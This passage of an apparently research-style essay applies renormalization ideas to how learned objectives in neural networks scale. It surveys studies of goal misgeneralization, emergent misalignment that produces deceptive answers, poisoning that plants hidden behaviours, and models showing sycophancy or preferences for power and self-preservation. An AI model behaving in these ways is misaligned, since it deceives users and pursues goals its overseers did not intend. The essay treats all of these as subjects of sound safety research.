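In the Ising chain, the same change in coupling can come from coarse-graining or from heating. Removing every second spin, called decimation, lowers the coupling K from 1 to 0.66, and so does raising the temperature by about half. Decimation still describes the same magnet, because the correlation between spins originally two places apart stays at 0.58. Heating lowers that correlation to 0.34.

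On this view, researchers still have to discover and justify a network's natural scale. Greenspan and colleagues expect that a single such scale, if it exists, will combine several measures, such as kernel eigenvalue, noise level, the granularity of text and some summary of how representations change across layers. The forum post *Renormalization Redux* gives a reason to expect this. The inverse of width sets how strongly neurons interact at first, but the ratio of depth to width governs how the effect builds up through the layers, so neither quantity can be interpreted without the other.

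The best reply is that heating fails as a coarse-graining only because no other setting changes to compensate for it. If a rule adjusts the other settings to keep the observable fixed, changing the width or the amount of data can define a flow from one model to another. Hyperparameter transfer works roughly this way, since developers find a good learning rate on a narrow network and then use μP to scale it for a much wider one. Peraza Coppola and colleagues did something similar with data, adjusting the noise and the quartic coupling so that a model with 500 examples matched one with 1,000.

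Greenspan and colleagues partly accept this. In their review of earlier work, they distinguish an "intra-model" flow, which truncates one network's kernel modes, from an "inter-model" flow through a space of hyperparameters such as width and depth.

The remaining disagreement, as I see it, is that a flow between models can predict the effect of training a larger network but can't bound the effect of details hidden inside a particular one.

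 ‌The rule also preserves only the observable that its designers chose. In the two-feature example, matching networks by training error would barely constrain L₋.

### Noise level in diffusion models

Diffusion models, whose scale is the noise level, come closest to passing all five checks, but the standard version still falls short. It shrinks every wave in an image by the same factor and adds the same amount of noise to each, so fine detail disappears first only because it is usually weaker. For example, if a wave with k ripples has variance 1/k², noise with variance 0.01 equals the signal at k = 10 and exceeds it for all finer waves. Images with unusually strong texture would lose their details in a different order.

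*Generative diffusion model with inverse renormalization group flows* (2025) instead derives the noise schedule from renormalization, so the noise removes the finest waves first, whatever their strength. But ordering the noise by scale doesn't make the match with renormalization exact. *Everything at Every Scale* (2026) describes another model that removes fine waves first, and presents renormalization only as an analogy.

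*Renormalization Group Flow Matching for Scalable Local Generative Modeling* (Masuki and Ashida, 2026) uses an exact renormalization flow as the path from image to noise. This flow removes information. *Entropic hypocoercivity via the Polchinski flow* (2026) describes exact renormalization as a noisy observation of the original system that starts out perfect and ends up independent of it. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) recounts a related result by Cotler and Rezchikov, in which the flow follows the steepest descent in relative entropy, which here measures how far a distribution is from a Gaussian.

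Masuki and Ashida also supply a rescaling rule, which discards the finest waves once they have become independent Gaussian noise and puts the rest on a coarser grid. To generate an image, they run the process backwards and draw fresh random values for the discarded waves. This recovers the right distribution of images but not the original image. The flow ends at a Gaussian when the scale reaches the size of the whole image.

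They prove that nearness survives too. Let ℓ be the current length scale and L the width of the image. To keep the final error below ε, the model needs to look only at a surrounding region whose size grows as

ℓ [ln L + ln(1/ε)].

After rescaling, ℓ stays at about one grid spacing, so the region grows only with the logarithm of the image's width. In standard diffusion, correctly denoising one patch can depend on distant parts of the image at intermediate noise levels. In a test on a one-dimensional Ising model, the new method reproduced correlations well beyond the network's receptive field, while standard flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, made large errors at long distances.

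The proof assumes that interactions stay local throughout the flow, which *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* describes as a stronger form of the usual assumption in physics. Real images may not satisfy this assumption. Masuki and Ashida's method generated much more coherent faces than the standard method, but at 256 × 256 pixels some still had mismatched features.

The error ε is also a kind of average, the 2-Wasserstein distance between two distributions, so a small bound on ε can allow a large error in a rare case. For example, if one image in a million changes by a distance of 10 and the rest don't change, the 2-Wasserstein distance is at most √(10² / 1,000,000) = 0.01.

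Even if noise passed every check, it would have limited use for studying objectives, because it coarse-grains the images rather than the network that generates them. It can show which features of a face are large-scale, but not which parameters control the network's behaviour.

### When different schemes agree

Physicists can often choose among several coarse-graining schemes without changing the result. For the aligned Ising chain, removing every second spin gives the same exponents as removing two of every three. Greenspan and colleagues write that many notions of scale in physics lead to the same renormalized theory.

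The square-lattice Ising model shows that schemes can agree on exponents while looking very different. A transformation called Kramers–Wannier duality relates a lattice with coupling K to another with coupling K*, where

sinh 2K · sinh 2K* = 1.

A strongly coupled lattice with K = 0.6 corresponds to a weakly coupled one with K* = 0.31. The two couplings are equal only at the critical value, about 0.441. The two lattices describe the same thermodynamics, but a single spin in one corresponds to a line of bonds in the other.

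The critical model can also be described using fermions, variables that each involve a line of the original spins. Greenspan and colleagues point out that a simple local smoothing of the fermions becomes nonlocal when translated back into spins. The scheme is still consistent and the large-scale behaviour is the same, but nearness is obvious only in the fermion description. If a network fails the nearness check, the problem may therefore be the choice of variables. Kernel modes or combinations of neurons might interact more simply than individual neurons do.

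*Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* (van Enter, Fernández and Sokal, 1992) proves that some other common schemes, including decimation, can leave a low-temperature Ising model with no usable set of couplings, and so with no coupling that could grow or shrink. The remaining spins still have a well-defined probability distribution, but no energy function with interactions of finite total strength produces it, even if those interactions can have any range and involve any number of spins.

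The theorem concerns infinite lattices. A finite network always has some energy function, but that function could contain so many long-range interactions that it is no simpler than the original network.

In physics, two coarse-graining schemes usually need to preserve the same observable and approach the same fixed point to agree. Researchers have not established a shared fixed point for trained networks, so they can't assume that two axes will agree. For example, plain gradient descent learns strong modes first, whereas spectral gradient descent finishes learning the weak ones first. Ordering features by training time would therefore match ordering them by strength under plain gradient descent, but reverse it under spectral gradient descent.

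### Couplings that fade but still matter

Even when a scheme passes the first four checks, discarding every coupling that shrinks can still lead to wrong conclusions. Physicists call a coupling dangerously irrelevant if it shrinks under coarse-graining but setting it to zero changes the large-scale behaviour. Michael Fisher introduced the idea to explain why the standard scaling argument gave the wrong exponents for magnets in more than four dimensions.

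Berche, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Phase transitions above the upper critical dimension*, start from a simple formula for a magnet's free energy. With no external field, it is

f = ½ r m² + ¼ u m⁴,

where m is the magnetization and r measures how far the temperature is from its critical value. Below the critical temperature r is negative, and the free energy is lowest at

m = (|r|/u)^(1/2).

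In d dimensions, the quartic coupling u has scaling exponent 4 − d, so in five dimensions it halves whenever the length scale doubles. But setting u to zero leaves only ½ r m² in the free energy. When r is negative, this term falls without limit as m grows, so the predicted magnetization is infinite.

The error is easy to miss in a scaling argument. Coarsening by a factor b gives

m(r, u) = b^(−(d−2)/2) m(b²r, b^(4−d)u).

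Choosing b = |r|^(−1/2) turns this into

m(r, u) = |r|^((d−2)/4) m(−1, |r|^((d−4)/2) u).

Near the critical temperature, the second argument of the last factor approaches zero and the factor grows. Including this growth gives the correct scaling for the magnetization in five dimensions, |r|^(1/2), whereas treating the factor as a constant gives |r|^(3/4). With u = 1 and r = −0.01, the mistaken formula gives 0.03 instead of 0.1. Fisher's correction leaves the renormalization flow unchanged and changes only the step that sets u to zero.

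Whether u is dangerous depends on the observable and can also depend on the spatial pattern of the magnetization. *Scaling and Finite-Size Scaling above the Upper Critical Dimension* (2024) notes that u is harmless for the susceptibility, which measures how strongly the magnet responds to a weak field. When r = −1, reducing u from 1 to 0.01 raises the magnetization from 1 to 10 but leaves the susceptibility at 0.5. According to *On the role of Fourier modes in finite-size scaling* (2015), u is dangerous for the uniform pattern but not for patterns that vary across the magnet.

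Physicists took a long time to work out which observables were affected. They first applied Fisher's idea only to the free energy and quantities derived from it, but Berche and colleagues argue that in finite systems it must also cover the correlation length. Similarly, a discarded coupling that is harmless for one measure of a network's behaviour may still affect others.

### An objective that matters only in rare situations

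A learned objective could be dangerously irrelevant if a small internal difference determines a choice that rarely arises. One example is the agent trained in mazes where every door is red. Let g be how much more the agent values an object's being a door than its being red. In an ordinary maze, a red door is the best destination whatever g is. In a rare maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door, the agent goes to the door if g is positive and to the red object if g is negative.

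Suppose that coarse-graining shrinks g from 0.1 to 0.001. The agent still makes the same choice, because only the sign of g matters. Setting g to zero leaves a tie, and a slightly negative value reverses the choice. The coupling's effect therefore doesn't fade as the coupling shrinks. This toy case depends on the agent always taking the option with the higher value. If the agent chose partly at random, the effect could fade too. With g = 0.02 and random variation of typical size 1 in its valuations, it would pick the door only slightly more than half the time.

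The choice of observable is decisive for a worst-case guarantee. If one maze in a million separates the two goals, reversing the sign of g changes the agent's average success rate by at most one in a million, so an analyst could correctly certify that the discarded details have almost no effect on average. But the agent's behaviour changes completely in the mazes that separate the goals. Over 100 million mazes, it would make about 100 wrong choices, and someone who knew about the weakness could deliberately cause many more.

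A guarantee that covered every maze would have to rule out even tiny changes in g, or keep g in the coarse description even though it is small. Fisher did the latter for magnets by keeping u, but physicists knew that u existed and how the magnetization depended on it. An analyst who ranks a network's features by size and drops the smallest would discard g without learning that it controlled anything. Greenspan and colleagues accept that such failures could reveal cases where worst-case guarantees are impossible.

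## Measuring whether a learned objective grows or shrinks in trained networks

Theory alone can't tell us whether a small internal difference between two goals fades in real networks, so we have to measure it. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured a scaling exponent for a learned objective. Researchers have measured exponents for several other behaviours of language models, and some experiments come close to measuring one for an objective.

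### How to measure the exponent

The measurement starts with pairs of networks that have the same architecture and about the same training loss but have learned different objectives. A researcher could create a pair by adding a few corrective examples to one network's training data, or by training many networks from different random starting weights and choosing two that learned different objectives. The researcher also needs a fixed set of test inputs on which the two objectives lead to different behaviour. The gap g is the difference between the two networks' scores on these inputs, where a score could be the share of mazes in which a network goes to the intended goal.

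The researcher then multiplies one scale axis, such as width, by a factor b and trains new pairs. Everything else has to stay fixed or follow a suitable scaling rule, such as μP for the learning rate. If the average gap changes from g to g′, the exponent is

y = ln(g′/g) / ln b.

Suppose the gap is 0.40 at width 256, 0.20 at width 512 and 0.10 at width 1,024 (invented numbers). Each doubling halves the gap, so y = −1 in the direction of growing width. The difference between the objectives is then irrelevant if wider networks count as coarser. If narrower networks count as coarser, as in pruning, the same data give y = +1 and the difference is relevant. A power law fits any two points, so the third width is needed to check the fit. If the gap at width 1,024 were 0.16, the exponent would be −1 for the first doubling and −0.32 for the second, so no single exponent would fit all three widths.

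Error bars come from repeating the experiment with different seeds, the numbers that determine a network's random starting weights and the order of its training data. If the gap varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.2, then with 100 pairs at each width, the standard error of y between the narrowest and widest networks is about 0.15. With five pairs it is about 0.66, so the experiment could hardly distinguish a y of −1 from a y of 0. Canale (2026) makes a similar calculation in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* for a power law fitted to five model sizes that span a factor of 100. A 95% interval of ±0.1 around the exponent requires the measurement at each size to be accurate to about 11%.

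The gap can also shrink simply because wider networks fit the training data more closely. In the two-feature example, if both networks have fully learned the sum of the features, their predictions on training inputs typically differ by a tenth of the gap, and a closer fit shrinks both differences together. Reporting a second exponent, for the difference in training predictions, would therefore help. If the two exponents are equal, the difference between the networks' learned objectives has shrunk no faster than the difference between their predictions on training inputs.

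### CoinRun and the choice of zero

The best-known demonstration of a wrongly learned goal uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. An agent might do this because it has learned to move right or to reach the end wall. To find out which, they made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. However, the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The agent's behaviour and its reward estimates therefore suggested different goals, and a researcher would have to choose which one to track.

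In this game, randomizing the reward's position in 2% of training levels helped a lot, and randomizing it in more levels helped more. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, after which the agent could find coins anywhere. But in a maze version of the task, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept using location as a substitute for the reward until the reward could appear across quite a large region.

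These experiments changed the composition of the training data, which is a control parameter, so they can't give an exponent. But they suggest a way to make pairs of agents, by training one without corrective levels and the other with 2% of them. Both should finish ordinary levels, but they behave differently when the coin moves. One could measure this difference at several network widths.

Such an experiment would need a baseline, because an agent that runs to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that this small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. An agent trained with the paper's own method got the coin in 65.42% of levels. Its raw score is about a tenth higher than the standard agent's, but its lead over the baseline is 2.7 times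 as large. If the standard agent and this one were networks of width 256 and 512, the exponent would be 0.15 for the raw score and 1.45 for the lead over the baseline.

The intended goal may be harder to track inside the agent. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If so, no direction in its activations would correspond to the intended goal, and researchers could measure only a behavioural gap.

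### Networks that differ only in their seed

Chance alone can produce networks that score alike on a standard test but generalize differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. On the standard test, every network scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two networks gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. A diagnostic test included pairs in which the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, which usually changes the claim. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The lowest scorers behaved as if one sentence follows from another whenever the two share the same words.

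This experiment held every scale axis fixed, so it shows how much networks vary at one scale, but not whether there is a trend across scales. The variation is large enough that if someone trained one small network and one large one and found a 50-point difference on the diagnostic test, the seed alone might explain it.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that, among the same 100 networks, those that generalized well and those that relied on word overlap lie in separate basins of the loss, with a barrier of higher loss between them. Relevance describes what happens to a small change near a fixed point, and two networks in separate basins may be too far apart for the definition to apply.

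*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that random starting weights and random data order had about equally large effects on behaviour outside the training distribution. The largest differences exceeded 90%, while accuracy on data from that distribution did not change.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, looked for the cause inside the network. They trained a small transformer with 278 different seeds on facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving it the coordinates. The final losses all fell within a 5% band. Each network then learned a new task about angles, using sets of four cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On sets that mixed the two regions, each network's best accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Differences in pretraining loss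 explained only 17% of this variation, and the seed used for the new task usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed.

Yang and Park then trained two of the poor networks to imitate a good one. Copying the good network's outputs on ordinary text raised agreement with it from 81% to about 84%, but accuracy on the mixed sets stayed at about 0.07. Copying the activations of its fifth layer raised accuracy to 0.28 in one network and 0.27 in the other. A coarse description that preserves only a network's outputs on ordinary text could therefore miss a difference in ability. The experiment didn't measure goals, however, and the result might not hold for them.

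In the language models Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, copying helped only when it used deep layers. With depth as the scale axis, layers nearer the output count as coarser, so the useful difference appears toward the coarse end. The comparison is between layers within fixed networks, so it doesn't show how the difference would change in a deeper network.

### When the average gap is misleading

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers with different seeds and sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied width and depth separately, although increasing either also added parameters. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some networks generalizing well and others badly. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, while the most common score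 jumped suddenly. Single-layer networks never succeeded at any width tested, even though they were perfectly accurate on the lengths they had trained on.

Clusters like these would make an exponent ambiguous. The invented gaps of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 could mean that the gap in every pair halves each time the width doubles. They could also mean that every pair has a gap of either 0 or 1, and the share with a gap of 1 falls from 40% to 20% to 10%. Both cases give y = −1. But in the second case, wrong goals become rarer while any network that has one still follows it as fully as before. Someone deploying a single large model would want to know which case applies, so the distribution of gaps matters as well as the average.

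Zhao and colleagues also found a counting task in which the average score fell over some ranges of size while the average among successful networks kept rising. An exponent fitted to the overall average could therefore have the wrong sign for the networks that had learned the task.

### Emergent misalignment across model sizes

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may start giving violent or deceptive answers to ordinary questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have measured it across a wide range of model sizes.

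Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned each model separately on insecure code and on secure code. They had both versions complete 240 neutral sentences and scored the answers from 0 to 10. Across GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, the gap between the two versions' average scores tended to be larger in larger models (r = 0.67). Only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, had a significant gap with both seeds.

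Model size was the intended scale axis, but the models also differed in family, architecture, pretraining and learning rate. These differences are large enough to make an exponent meaningless. The average gap was 1.12 for Qwen3-235B and 3.74 for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, which gives an exponent of y = 1.15 as size increases. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 has the same number of parameters but a gap of only 1.82, which gives y = 0.46. A model with 20 billion parameters had a gap of −0.97, and y can't be calculated from it because the logarithm of a negative gap is undefined.

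The two models in each pair also trained on different answers, but the procedure requires matched training. If larger models count as coarser, the trend is weak evidence that this kind of misalignment is relevant. The trend's direction is uncertain at smaller sizes. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which larger models were less misaligned, although that trend was not statistically significant.

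They also followed the gap through training. In runs that ended with a significant gap, the model had learned 93% of the coding task on average by the last checkpoint without one. If earlier training counts as coarser, coarsening removes the misalignment well before the coding skill, as it would an irrelevant variable. But a larger test might have detected the misalignment earlier, since a gap can exist without being statistically significant. When they used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, misalignment appeared at about 39% progress.

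*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tracked training progress by loss instead of step count. In most cases misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss fell, and changing the learning schedule made little difference. A logarithmic rise has no constant exponent, and it could look like a late onset to someone who recorded only when the gap became significant.

The result also depends on the test questions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, scored fine-tuned models on 822 prompts. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt was from the fine-tuning data in the model's activations. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. A prompt could be close to the data in a small model and far from it in a large one, so using the same questions doesn't guarantee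 that the test is equally sensitive at every size.

Superficial features of the training data also affect measured misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but that a difference in response length explained most of the effect. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that common tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment. They also show that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways. A researcher who fits one exponent to the overall rate could therefore miss one kind of bad behaviour growing while another shrinks.

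### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

A clean model and one with a planted hidden behaviour make a better-matched pair, because they act alike on ordinary inputs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant such a behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned share of the training text fell from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest. They trained three models with different seeds for each setting.

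Model size and dataset size grew together, since each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. For the two smaller model sizes, the experiments also varied the dataset alone, from half the usual amount to double, and the effect stayed similar. With the number of poisoned documents fixed, the planted behaviour neither grew nor faded noticeably, so y is close to 0 and the behaviour looks marginal along both axes. The choice of what to hold fixed matters, because keeping the poisoned share constant would have increased the number of poisoned documents about 22-fold along with the data.

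In the Bayesian model, the complexity penalty eventually outweighs a fixed number of distinguishing examples. The examples' effect did not fade over this range, although the effect of a logarithmic penalty would be hard to detect. Every poisoned model was also well past the threshold for success, which could hide a slow trend.

The number of documents needed is a more sensitive measure, but the main experiments tried only 100, 250 and 500. Since 100 did not work and 250 did, the number needed could have changed by up to a factor of 2.5 in either direction between the smallest and largest models, so its scaling exponent with model size could be between about −0.3 and 0.3. A planted response to a specific cue is also much simpler than a goal that guides behaviour in many situations.

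### Measured exponents for related behaviours

Some studies do report exponents, and the sign can depend on the behaviour. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured how strongly a prompt's contents influence a language model's next word. In the Pythia models, the influence of false statements scaled with model size with an exponent of −0.258, and that of random words with an exponent of +0.156. Doubling the model's size would weaken the first by about 16% and strengthen the second by about 11%. Although these trends are measured precisely, neither behaviour is an objective.

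The sign of the trend can also depend on the axis. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) tested how well language models generalize from new facts about a taxonomy. More pretraining improved correct generalization, but larger models trained on the same amount of new data did worse. A researcher who increased model size and pretraining together might see no trend because the two effects cancelled.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring objectives. In a synthetic task, it trained language models to take a series of steps toward a goal, then split their errors into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which is not. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. Since a wrong goal would produce bias, this suggests that wrong goals have less effect in larger models. The evidence is limited, though, because the training data supported only one goal and gave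 the models no similar goal to learn instead.

Canale measured how much computing it takes to correct a behaviour in the Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. All models received the same kind of corrective training until the behaviour fell below a fixed rate. "Risky preferences" are answers that favour things like power or self-preservation:

| Behaviour | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Exponent of the computing needed | Interval, adjusted for multiple tests |
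|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% to 12% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky preferences | 37% to 48%, with no clear trend | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 61% to 96% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

These exponents describe how many corrective examples it takes to change a behaviour, and this number can change differently from the behaviour itself. Larger models agreed with the user far more often, but did not clearly need more corrective examples. The exponent also depends on the target. It was 0.09 (recomputed for this comparison) when the rate of false answers had to fall to 10%, and 0.57 when Canale asked for the rate to halve instead.

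We can estimate exponents for the behaviours from the smallest and largest models. As model size increases, the rate of false answers has an exponent of about −0.30. The exponent for agreement with the user is 0.09 using the raw rate, or 0.29 after subtracting the 50% that counts as neutral. These are not exponents for an objective either, because architecture and pretraining also varied between the sizes, and the models were not matched pairs with different goals.

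Canale also proves a result that would apply to a gap between objectives. If a quantity is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a single power law fitted to small models underestimates it in large ones. Suppose a gap of 0.40 at width 256 consists of 0.39 that halves with every doubling of width and 0.01 that stays constant. The gap at width 1,024 would be 0.1075, and a power law fitted to these two widths would have an exponent of about −0.95. That fit predicts a gap of 0.008 at width 16,384, but the true gap would be 0.016, with more than half of it coming from the constant part.
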